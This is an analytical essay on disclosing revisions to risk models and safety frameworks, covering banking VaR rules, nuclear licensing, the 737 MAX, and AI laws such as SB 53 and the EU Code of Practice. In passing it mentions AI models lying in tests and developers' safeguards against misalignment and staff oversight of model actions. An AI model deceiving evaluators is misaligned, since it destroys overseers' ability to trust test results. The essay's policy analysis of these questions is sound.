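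Common Dreams (2013) reprints a passage from the Senate report on the model change. The CIO's traders, risk staff and analysts frequently attacked the accuracy of the bank's risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the results for this portfolio. Analysts concluded that the existing VaR model overstated the risk. In late January, while the CIO was over its own VaR limit, the bank "hurriedly adopted" an alternative that cut the CIO's VaR roughly in half.

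The CIO exceeded other limits too. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013) reports that it broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012. According to the Senate report, the bank largely ignored such breaches or ended them by raising the limit. A higher limit and a more lenient model both make it easier for a portfolio to pass. An outsider who knows the limit can see when it rises, but a more lenient model lowers the estimated risk without changing the limit.

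On 13 April 2012, JPMorgan published first-quarter earnings that gave the Chief Investment Office's average value at risk as $67 million. The release did not mention that the model had changed or that the bank had a second, much higher figure for the same risk. On 10 May, when it disclosed the trading losses, the bank went back to the old model and gave the average for the same quarter as $129 million. Both figures covered the same positions, so the $62 million difference came from the choice of model.

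People disagree about whether the new model was a mistake or a deliberate move. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) says the bank gave the impression, which the media repeated, that it had simply installed a model with a serious bug. The article objects to this impression, and says the blog had assumed from the start that the bank knew the model would let the CIO take much bigger risks. The timing and the CIO's pressure for lower risk estimates support this suspicion.

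There was a bug, though. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that a spreadsheet behind the new model was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided it by their sum:

$$\text{intended: } \frac{r_2 - r_1}{(r_1 + r_2)/2} \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } \frac{r_2 - r_1}{r_1 + r_2}$$

If a rate rose from 90 to 110, the spreadsheet should have calculated 20/100, or 20%, but it calculated 20/200, or 10%. Every movement therefore looked half as large as it was, which made the market seem less volatile and lowered the VaR. The task force could not say exactly how much the error lowered the VaR.

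The two explanations are compatible, because a bank in a hurry to get a lower number has less reason to check a model that produces one. In accounting terms, the January change combined a new method, which analysts had at least argued for, with an unintended arithmetic error. An honest announcement in April could have disclosed the new method but not the error, which the bank had not yet found. It would still have given investors and analysts a reason to ask why the figure had halved.

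The right VaR may not have warned anyone of the coming losses. The final loss was about 48 times the higher figure of $129 million. The comparison is a little unfair because VaR covers one day and the losses built up over months, but VaR also doesn't measure how large the worst losses might be. The higher figure would have shown that the CIO was carrying far more risk than the published number implied, but not that the bank could lose billions.

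By the first quarter of 2013, JPMorgan was disclosing such changes. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reposted a news report that the bank had adopted at least its fourth VaR model for these derivatives since January 2012. This time JPMorgan explained that it wanted to be consistent with similar products elsewhere in its investment bank, and it called the effect on average VaR "insignificant". But it measured that effect on its fixed-income business and on the investment bank's trading and credit portfolio. A large change for one group of derivatives might barely affect totals of that size.

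### What Item 305 requires

American law already had a rule on changes to risk models. The SEC adopted Item 305 of Regulation S-K in January 1997, according to its *Questions and Answers About the New “Market Risk” Disclosure Rules* (1997). Item 305 requires listed companies to publish figures for their market risk, the risk of losses from changes in prices, interest rates or exchange rates. The details below come from the rule's text in the 2013 edition of the federal regulations, cited here as the SEC's *Quantitative and qualitative disclosures about market risk* (2013).

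A company can choose a table of its holdings and their expected cash flows, a sensitivity analysis of what it would lose if prices moved by a certain amount, or VaR. If it chooses either of the last two, it must describe the model and the assumptions and parameters that readers need to understand the result. For VaR, these include how the model defines a loss, the confidence level, the period covered and how the company adds up different kinds of risk. It must also explain any material change in its risk since the previous year.

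A further rule applies if the company changes its method or the "key model characteristics, assumptions, and parameters", and the effect is material. It must then explain why, and it must give readers comparable figures in one of two ways:

- **Recalculate the past.** The company publishes last year's figure again using the new method.
- **Run both methods.** The company publishes this year's figure using the new method, and also publishes the figures for both years using the old one.

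Suppose a company's value at risk (VaR) was 70 last year, and this year the old model gives 130 and a new model gives 65. If the company could publish only the 70 and the 65, its risk would appear to have fallen slightly. Under the first option, it might report that the new model would have given 35 last year, which shows that the risk has nearly doubled. Under the second, it reports this year's figure from both models, so the reader sees the rise from 70 to 130 on the old model and also that the new model halves the current figure. The second option is more informative because it separates the change in risk from the change in method, while the first shows the trend but not the old model's current figure.

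The rule would have suited JPMorgan's change well, since the bank could evidently still run the old model in May. But the rule is written mainly for annual reports. According to a 2008 SEC staff answer, reproduced in PwC's *Question 112.01*, a quarterly report needs this disclosure only if there has been a material change since the last annual report. JPMorgan published its April figure in an earnings release about four weeks before its quarterly report. A company can therefore publish a risk figure before the rule requires it to explain how it calculated the figure.

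The rule also lets the company decide whether the effect of a change is material, so the problem Munter described recurs. It requires reasons but sets no standard for them. A bank could comply by saying that it changed its model because the old one was "too conservative". Readers would still be better off, because they could see the dollar effect of that judgement.

### What the rules rely on

These rules work partly because every figure is an amount of money. IAS 8 defines an estimate as a monetary amount, and Item 305 requires companies to give their risk figures in their reporting currency. A company can therefore subtract the old figure from the new one and publish the difference. Anthropic could not do this when it restated its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, because the rating was expressed in words.

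Monetary risk estimates can also be checked against actual losses. Under Item 305, a company may report how often its losses exceeded its VaR. If losses exceed a 95% VaR on one day in five, the VaR is plainly too low. A "very low" rating for the risk of a catastrophe can't be tested this way.

Auditors are the second support, but they failed badly at Waste Management. Arthur Andersen identified the improper practices and calculated much of their effect, yet it approved the accounts every year. Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer in Waste Management's history as a public company had previously worked as an auditor at Andersen. Andersen had written down its objections, however, so the SEC could later show what management had known. AI developers have no equivalent examiner who must approve a risk rating before publication. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports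 come closest. METR found one rating inadequately supported, but the rating did not change.

The rules are also backed by liability. Waste Management's former chief executive and three colleagues settled the SEC's case in 2005 for $30.87 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waste Firm Settles SEC Fraud Suit*. The company paid $26.84 million of that, which weakens the deterrent, but the former chief executive paid $2.3 million. The former chief financial officer was not part of that settlement, but the SEC announced that a later judgment required him to pay more than $4 million and barred him for life from running a public company. The SEC also settled with Arthur Andersen and four of its former partners, *CFO* reports.

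JPMorgan agreed in September 2013 to pay far more, $920 million to the SEC and three other agencies, of which $200 million went to the SEC. It also admitted the facts behind the SEC's charges, according to NYU's database of enforcement cases. But those charges concerned overvalued trades and weak controls, which had led the bank to misstate its first-quarter results, not the missing explanation of its VaR model. Even in banking, then, the SEC acted on the wrong profit figure, a definite amount that it could prove was false. It would be much harder to prove that an AI developer's estimate of "very low" risk was false when it was published, since the developer could reply that it had never defined the term.

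## Nuclear plant rules and the Boeing 737 MAX

Accounting rules mostly govern how a company explains a revision it has already made, whereas US nuclear rules determine which changes a power plant's operator may make alone and which first need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The nuclear rules rely on the final safety analysis report, which serves many of the purposes of a safety case. The operator submits this report when applying for a licence. It describes the plant, the limits on its design, and the analyses showing that its safety systems would work in an accident.

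### Which changes need approval

The main rule is Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR). The operator first decides whether a proposal counts as a change, a step engineers call screening. It counts if it affects a design function described in the report (safety-related or not), how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Repainting a corridor would not normally count, but fitting a slower pump to a cooling system probably would. The rule also covers procedures, including the report's assumptions about what staff will do in an emergency and how quickly.

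If the proposal is a change, the operator compares it with eight criteria. Meeting any one of them means that the operator must obtain a licence amendment before going ahead:

- **More than a minimal increase in risk.** Four criteria cover the frequency of accidents already analysed, the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, and the consequences of either.
- **Something new.** Two cover the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed.
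- **A design limit.** One applies if the change would exceed or alter a limit on a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel.
- **A different method.** The last applies if the operator departs from the method of evaluation described in the safety analysis report.

The operator also needs an amendment for any change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence.

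If the operator concludes that it can proceed without NRC approval, it must write down why none of the eight criteria applies. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and at least every 24 months it sends the NRC a brief description of each change with a summary of the evaluation. Few AI developers' accounts of their revisions contain anything similar. For example, Anthropic described version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as two minor updates. An equivalent duty would have required it to record why it thought the other edits were also minor.

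The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for the agency's inspectors, separates the question of whether a proposal needs a recorded evaluation from whether it needs approval. An operator that wrongly decides at the screening step that a proposal isn't a "change" will therefore neither apply the eight criteria nor report the proposal to the NRC.

Small increases can also add up. The rule does not define "minimal", and it requires the operator to compare each proposal with the safety analysis report as modified by earlier changes, including those made since the report was last updated. Ten small increases in accident frequency could each pass, because the criteria include no running total.

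### Changing the method instead of the plant

The criterion on methods is the closest nuclear equivalent to a rule on changed assumptions. An operator may alter an element of an existing method without approval only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". A conservative result makes the plant look less safe, with a smaller margin below the limit. The operator may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

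Suppose a building around a reactor can withstand a pressure of 60 units, and the existing method calculates that an accident would produce 50. If the operator changes one element of the method and gets 53, it may adopt the revision without NRC approval, because the calculated margin has shrunk from 10 to 7. If it gets 42, it needs approval. The lower figure may well be more accurate, but it would let the operator use up margin that the NRC relied on when it granted the licence. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the agency said when it adopted this wording in 1999 that it wanted to allow only "a small degree of flexibility" when results became less cautious.

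This asymmetry addresses the incentive JPMorgan's traders had in 2012. Under an equivalent rule, the bank could have adopted a model that doubled its value at risk without asking anyone. It would have needed approval for a model that halved it, unless its regulator had already approved that model for the same purpose. An AI developer under such a rule could freely assume more capable attackers, but would need someone else's agreement to assume less capable ones.

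The NRC's staff also considered cases where an operator changes both the plant and the method of analysing it. In 1997 they concluded that comparing results from two different methods was not a valid way to decide whether a plant change needed approval. The operator has to analyse the plant before and after the change using the same valid method.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Plant before the change | 50 | 44 |
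| Plant after the change | 54 | 48 |

In this invented example, the change to the plant raises the pressure by 4 under either method, but an operator that compared the old figure of 50 with the new figure of 48 would report a fall of 2. Item 305 is meant to prevent the same comparison in companies' market-risk figures.

### Updating the safety analysis report

Section 50.71(e), in eCFR's *Maintenance of records, making of reports*, requires the operator to keep the safety analysis report up to date. A power plant's operator must file a revision every year or within six months of each refuelling, with no more than 24 months between revisions. Each revision must include the effects of all changes to the plant and procedures that the report describes, along with the safety analyses supporting those changes.

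The rule is unusually specific about how to show what changed. The operator must submit replacement pages and a list of the pages now in force. Each replacement page must have a mark beside the changed part, such as a vertical line in the margin, and a date or change number. The operator must also identify changes it made on its own authority under Section 50.59 and has not yet reported. An authorised officer must certify that the submission accurately presents the changes since the previous submission, or that there were none.

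The result combines a redline, which shows where the text changed, with something close to a revision account, in which summaries of evaluations explain why the operator thought it could make the change. The certification also makes an omission a false statement by a named person. Meta's replacement of its framework in March 2025, which made two material changes under the same version number, would have broken several of these requirements.

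A change can still be missing from the report for up to 30 months. Each revision only has to be accurate as of six months before its filing date, so a change made just after that cut-off can wait for the next revision, which may be filed 24 months later. That delay may be tolerable for a plant that runs for decades, but for a frontier AI developer it is long: three times the ten months between Anthropic's first sabotage report and its most recent risk report.

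### The 50 °F rule for emergency cooling

Nuclear regulation also has a numerical test for when a revised model matters. The test applies to models of the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. Operators can't try out these systems by breaking the largest pipe in a working plant, so they calculate what would happen. Section 50.46, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, limits the calculated peak temperature of the fuel cladding to 2,200 °F. The rule defines the model to include the computer programs, their inputs and their assumptions.

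An operator that changes the model or finds an error in it must estimate the effect on the peak temperature. The change or error is significant if it moves that temperature by more than 50 °F from the figure given by the last acceptable model. A series of changes and errors is also significant if the absolute values of their temperature effects add up to more than 50 °F.

At least once a year, the operator must report the nature and estimated effect of every change or error that affects the calculated temperature. If the change or error is significant, the operator must report it within 30 days and include a proposed schedule for redoing the analysis or taking other action to show that the plant complies. If a correction raises the calculated temperature above 2,200 °F or breaches another of the rule's limits, the operator must also propose immediate steps to fix the problem.

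Suppose an operator's last acceptable model gave a peak of 2,000 °F. The operator then finds an error that adds 30 °F, adopts a better description of heat transfer that subtracts 25 °F, and updates an assumption, which adds 10 °F.

$$\text{net change} = 30 - 25 + 10 = +15\ {}^\circ\text{F}$$

$$\text{sum of sizes} = |30| + |-25| + |10| = 65\ {}^\circ\text{F} > 50\ {}^\circ\text{F}$$

The three revisions together count as significant, so the operator has to report within 30 days, even though the new peak of 2,015 °F differs little from the old one and is still far below the limit.

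Adding up the sizes of the revisions prevents increases and decreases from cancelling out. The small net change depends on all three revisions being right. If the better description of heat transfer were wrong, the peak would be 2,040 °F. The sum also indicates how much of the original analysis the operator has had to replace. A model that needs 65 °F of revisions is less trustworthy than one that needs 15 °F, even if both end at the same temperature. Munter raised the same objection to offsetting accounting errors, but Section 50.46 addresses it with a numerical rule.

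In the invented reconciliation of an AI developer's risk estimate, the two steps cancelled out, but their sizes add up to 0.20, twice the original estimate. With the steps in the other order, the sum would be 0.10. Either total would alert readers to a revision that they could not see from the headline figure.

The nuclear test has a related weakness. Its text does not specify what counts as a single revision. An operator that treated the error of +30 and the improvement of −25 as one correction of +5 would get a sum of 15 and could wait for the annual report. To catch this, inspectors would have to notice that the correction had two parts.

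Unlike accounting standards, the rule applies to changes and errors alike. The operator must still say which it was, but it cannot avoid a report by calling an error an improvement. This makes sense if the purpose is to warn users that a figure has changed, since a change of method can alter a figure more than a correction does, as it did with METR's time horizons.

The rule also applies to companies that design reactors for others to run. If a company with an approved design finds an error in its cooling model, it must tell the NRC and every applicant and operator relying on that design. Lee and colleagues warn that a business that builds on another company's AI model may get no such notice.

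### When the operator makes the first judgement

The operator decides whether a proposal counts as a change, whether it departs from a method and whether an increase is minimal. NRC inspectors later check a sample of these decisions. The agency rewrote Section 50.59 in 1999 because operators had applied the previous criteria inconsistently, but disputes about the rule continued.

The best-known later case is San Onofre in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the plant's steam generators, which are large heat exchangers containing thousands of thin tubes, in 2010 and 2011. Edison evaluated the replacements under Section 50.59 and concluded that it did not need approval for the new design as a whole, although it sought amendments on some points. In January 2012 a tube leaked after less than a year of use, and inspections found unusual wear in many others. Edison closed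 the plant permanently the following year.

NRC inspectors reported in July 2012 that Edison had not adequately addressed, in two instances, whether it had departed from a method of evaluation. In one, it had used a different computer program for a stress analysis. The agency's inspector general later concluded that its inspectors had missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation in 2009, before the new generators went into service. A full review might still not have prevented the leak. The main technical fault was in the manufacturer's analysis of how fluid flowed around the tubes and made them vibrate, which was separate from the problems the inspectors raised about Edison's paperwork. The case shows that a written evaluation is unreliable if its first judgement is wrong, and that a regulator can read the evaluation and still miss the problem.

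In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting operators change some methods without its approval, even when the results are less cautious, if it had already approved the operator's programme for checking such methods. The programme would have to cover the method being changed, and the revised method would have to meet the programme's standards for credibility. The agency argues that computer models have improved greatly since 1999 and that the current rule discourages operators from replacing old methods with more realistic ones.

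That argument is partly right, because a rule that lets operators adopt cautious errors more easily than accurate improvements will sometimes preserve bad analysis. But an operator has little commercial reason to look for a method that shows a smaller margin, so most of the methods it wants to adopt will probably show a larger one. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve the process that produces those results but would no longer examine each result beforehand.

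The proposal would also let operators use probabilities to decide whether an increase is "minimal". *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), by the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety (ACRS), gives the limits. Each change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the yearly probability of damage to the reactor's core, and the cumulative figure would have to stay below 10⁻⁴. The cumulative limit would supply part of the running total that the present criteria lack, but it is fairly generous. A plant that started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ could make more than a hundred changes, each adding 4 × 10⁻⁷, and nearly double its risk before it reached the limit. Separate limits would apply to large early releases of radioactive material, and the operator would also have to preserve safety margins and layers of backup protection.

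The committee supports the proposal overall, but it notes that the draft guidance says little about how an operator should judge whether it has preserved those margins. NRC staff currently check such judgements when they review applications. The committee therefore recommends that early audits focus on "licensee self-approvals". Those audits will need experienced people, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC is losing staff faster than usual and faces a plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

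The public comment period closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman, quoted in POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, expects the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, so the 1999 criteria still apply.

### The 737 MAX and an assumption that stayed the same

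Section 50.59 includes the expected actions and response times of a plant's staff in what an operator must control. Boeing made a system on the 737 MAX more powerful but kept its old assumption about how pilots would respond, and two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where a control surface has to move further to have the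 same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. The revised system could also activate repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, as it did in both accidents.

Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it activated wrongly. It assumed they would recognise the familiar problem of a stabiliser moving when it shouldn't and respond correctly within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A real failure also set off several other alarms, and the pilots in the accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, added that Boeing had relevant evidence as early as 2012, when one of its own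 test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

The assumption about pilots did not change, but more came to depend on it, so a redline of the safety analysis would not have revealed this problem. The same thing can happen in an AI safety case if a developer gives a model more autonomy but still assumes that its staff will notice a harmful action in time.

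Investigators also found that information about the change to MCAS had not reached everyone who needed it. A joint review by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated key certification documents as the system changed, and that separate groups had received only fragments of information about it. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed told investigators that they did not.

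Boeing disputed the claim that it had kept the FAA uninformed. It said the agency had considered the final configuration of MCAS before certifying the aircraft, and that the company had followed the agency's process. The flight-test staff's knowledge partly supports this account. The company had also judged the low-speed extension no more hazardous than the high-speed case it had already analysed, and the FAA had accepted that the change did not need a new safety assessment. So the documents may have stayed out of date partly because Boeing classified the change as unimportant, much as an operator can wrongly dismiss a change at a nuclear plant.

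In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the extension of MCAS. The group, which decided on pilot training, then left the system out of its report, and pilots' manuals and training also omitted it. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

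Other factors contributed to the crashes besides Boeing's assumption about pilots and the missing updates. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. Their findings still support the criticism of Boeing's assumption, because it had to hold for ordinary crews on aircraft with ordinary maintenance problems.

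A rule like Section 50.59 might not have stopped the change to MCAS, since Boeing would have made the first judgement and had already convinced itself that the hazard was no greater. But the company would have had to write down its reasons, list the change in a regular report and put the 2.5-degree figure in the main safety document, with a mark in the margin. The people deciding on pilot training would then have had a single place to find it.

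Congress took a similar approach in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new type of large passenger aircraft must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. It must include this information in its submissions to the group that decides on training. It must also disclose any newly discovered information or change in design or analysis that would "materially alter" an earlier submission. The manufacturer still initially decides whether a change is material, but it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each knowing violation.

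## What AI laws and codes require when a framework or risk assessment changes

Some AI developers now have legal duties to disclose revisions, but they don't need a regulator's approval to change an assumption, as nuclear operators sometimes do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most leading developers have also signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Both the act and the code treat changes to a framework separately from changes to a particular model's risk assessment.

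| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: framework | Material modification | 30 days | Public | New framework and a justification |
| SB 53: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | By release | Public | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role |
| SB 53: internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | State emergency services office, in confidence | Summary |
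| EU Code: framework | Any update | Five business days after internal approval | EU AI Office | Full framework, with a changelog saying how and why it changed |
| EU Code: new model report | Putting a model on the market | By that date | EU AI Office | Full risk assessment and the case for accepting the risk |
| EU Code: updated model report | Case for accepting the risk materially undermined | A reasonable time, then five business days after approval | EU AI Office | Full updated report, with a changelog |

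### California's SB 53

The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year, according to the enacted text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

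SB 53 doesn't define the "material modification" that triggers the 30-day deadline or set a standard for the justification. A developer that made dozens of changes might comply by writing that it had updated its thresholds to reflect recent research, because the law requires a reason for the modification but not a list of what changed. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether to update three of the law's definitions, but "material modification" is not one of the terms it must review.

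xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 shows how much depends on the missing definition. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no published explanation. If xAI is a large frontier developer, as seems likely, and if the revision was material in the law's sense, xAI owed the public a justification by the end of July. It may have published one that Zhu missed. It could also argue that Zhu's test, which applies to single commitments, is not the legal one. But the revision removed a numerical limit on how often a model could lie in a test and still be deployed, and it would be hard to call that immaterial.

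A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If it only revises its view of the risk from a model it has already released, it doesn't have to publish a new report. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The duty doesn't cover models that only the developer's own staff use. For those, the developer sends summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

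SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That exception is fair, but the law does not separately require developers to correct such a statement once they learn it was wrong. Anthropic's February claim that it vetted users who were exempt from its classifiers might well be covered by this exception. If so, SB 53 would not have required the correction Anthropic published in August.

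Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish a required document, make a misleading statement or break their own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A developer that expects to miss a commitment therefore has a reason to weaken it first, since publishing the weaker text with a justification is lawful.

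A developer may be able to change how it applies its framework without changing the text. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required for High cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the requirement only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The 30-day rule applies when a developer modifies its framework, but a developer can say that it has only explained what the framework always meant.

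An outside auditor might catch such reinterpretations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of compliance from 2030, with the delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

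The Code requires more than SB 53 when a framework changes. Every update needs a changelog, a version number and a date, even if the change is not material. A signatory that replaced its framework under an old version number, as Meta did in March 2025, would breach this rule. But the changelog only has to describe "how and why" the framework changed, so a signatory can still summarise several changes in one vague line.

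Signatories must also assess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate or they are not following it. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. This could reveal problems that comparing framework texts would miss, such as OpenAI's unexplained handling of its rule on halting development. The Code doesn't expressly require signatories to send the assessment to the AI Office, though they must give the Office records of key decisions on request. SB 53 also requires a review at least every 12 months. Microsoft appears to have treated this minimum as a target when it cut discussions of its framework from every six months to once a year, citing regulatory obligations.

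The model report comes closest to a safety case. In it, the signatory must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would fail. OpenAI uses the same phrase in its Frontier Governance Framework. The signatory must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, describe the limits of its safeguards, and compare the risk with and without those safeguards.

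A signatory must update the report if something materially undermines the justification. The Code's examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the assessment was materially inaccurate. Anthropic's discovery that its classifiers had not been running on contractors' traffic would probably be grounds for an update. The signatory must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", but the Code sets no fixed deadline. For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or counts as similarly safe to a model already judged safe.

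The AI Office receives these documents unredacted, except for anything in a model report that national security law requires the signatory to remove. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercially sensitive material, and they don't have to publish the changelog. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a detail has been removed from a framework or only from the public summary. For example, the Code requires measurable risk tiers for the main risks, so xAI may have given the AI Office figures that its public text no longer contains.

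A signatory that ignores the Code may be breaking the AI Act, although breaking the Code is not itself an offence. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

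### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to republish their safety protocol after a material modification, but not to justify the change. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that brought the law much closer to California's SB 53, so it is unlikely to make developers disclose much about a revision that SB 53 does not.

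Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. What they reveal about revisions will depend on which versions of the framework the auditors read. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current framework accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. If a developer changes "will test" to "may test" and then doesn't test, it passes an audit against the new text, and the auditor has no reason to mention the old one.

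### METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU Code and updated in November 2025 to reflect SB 53. METR marks which passages come from which law. It warns that the document may not fully comply with either and does not represent METR's idea of a good framework.

The template also has its own changelog, in which METR explains its revisions to the sample text. The entry for version 1.1, from August 2025, lists what was removed or weakened as plainly as what was added, including "Removed red-teaming", "Reduced public transparency requirements" and a new exemption from security measures for models weaker than any whose weights are public. METR says it made the changes because the final Code differed from the draft it had worked from. Each entry links to a line-by-line comparison with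 the previous version, so readers can check the summary.

A developer could easily copy this format, but METR's changelog still has gaps. For version 1.2, METR mentions "significant changes" to the sections on risk selection and model reports without giving their direction. For version 1.1, it introduces a list of "various other changes" with the word "like", which implies that the list is incomplete. METR also had nothing to lose by being frank, since no company had promised to do the red-teaming that METR removed.

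### One changed assumption under both laws

Suppose a developer's framework lets it release a model only if it expects fewer than 0.15 serious harms a year. The developer expects 100 misuse attempts, each with a 0.02 chance of succeeding if it gets past the safeguards. It has always assumed that the safeguards miss one attempt in ten.

$$100 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.2 \text{ (too high)} \qquad\qquad 100 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.1 \text{ (acceptable)}$$

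If the developer halves the assumed failure rate, it can release a model it would otherwise have to withhold, without changing the framework.

| Duty | If the model is about to be released | If the model is already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: framework change | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| SB 53: transparency report | The public sees a summary of the result, which can omit the failure rate | Not triggered unless the model has changed substantially |
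| EU Code: framework changelog | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| EU Code: model report | The AI Office sees the new estimate and the case for the safeguards, but no changelog | Probably no immediate update; the change may appear in the next six-monthly one |

The EU Code is therefore the most likely to reveal the change, but only to the AI Office. Officials might have to find the change themselves by comparing reports, because a report on a new model does not count as an update of the previous model's report and so needs no changelog. They could do this only if the developer had stated the rate, which it may not have, because the Code accepts risk estimates in words such as "moderate".

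Once a model is on the market, the Code requires the developer to update its report mainly when a change weakens the case for accepting the risk. A developer that doubled its assumed failure rate would have to update the report, but one that halved the rate might not, because the change makes the case look stronger. By contrast, the nuclear rule on methods mainly restricts changes that make a plant look safer.

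Under California's ban on misleading statements, the Attorney General might have a case if the developer announced that tests had shown its safeguards to be twice as good, when it had only assumed so. A case would be much harder to make if the developer reported only that the risk was acceptable under its framework. The developer would probably reply that it had adopted the new rate in good faith.

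METR's template has a better trigger for reassessment. Its hypothetical developer promises to repeat its full risk assessment whenever there is a material change to its decision that the risk is acceptable "or its underlying assumptions". That wording covers changes in either direction. A developer that adopted it would have to reassess the model after halving the rate, though the public wouldn't necessarily learn the result. SB 53 would make the promise enforceable, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

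### The proposal to list every material change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. An entry for Microsoft's change might read, "We now discuss improvements to this framework every twelve months instead of every six. This is weaker and matches the legal minimum." Microsoft's own account did not say that the change weakened the commitment.

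The argument for the proposal is that present laws require the wrong thing. A justification explains why a framework changed, but readers can't assess the reasons for a change they don't know about. Zhu adds that undisclosed changes did not become less common after SB 53 took effect, though the comparison can't show whether the law made a difference. In its compliance framework, Anthropic goes further than SB 53 requires by promising a changelog as well as a justification, but because the promise is voluntary, the company decides how much the changelog covers.

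A list would also be easier to enforce, because the Attorney General would struggle to prove that a vague justification was inadequate. If a developer stated that its list was complete but had left out a weakened commitment, anyone with both versions of the framework could show the omission. Zhu notes that the AI Office already receives every update from signatories and could count the undisclosed changes itself. This would require no new law, but the public would benefit only if the Office published its findings.

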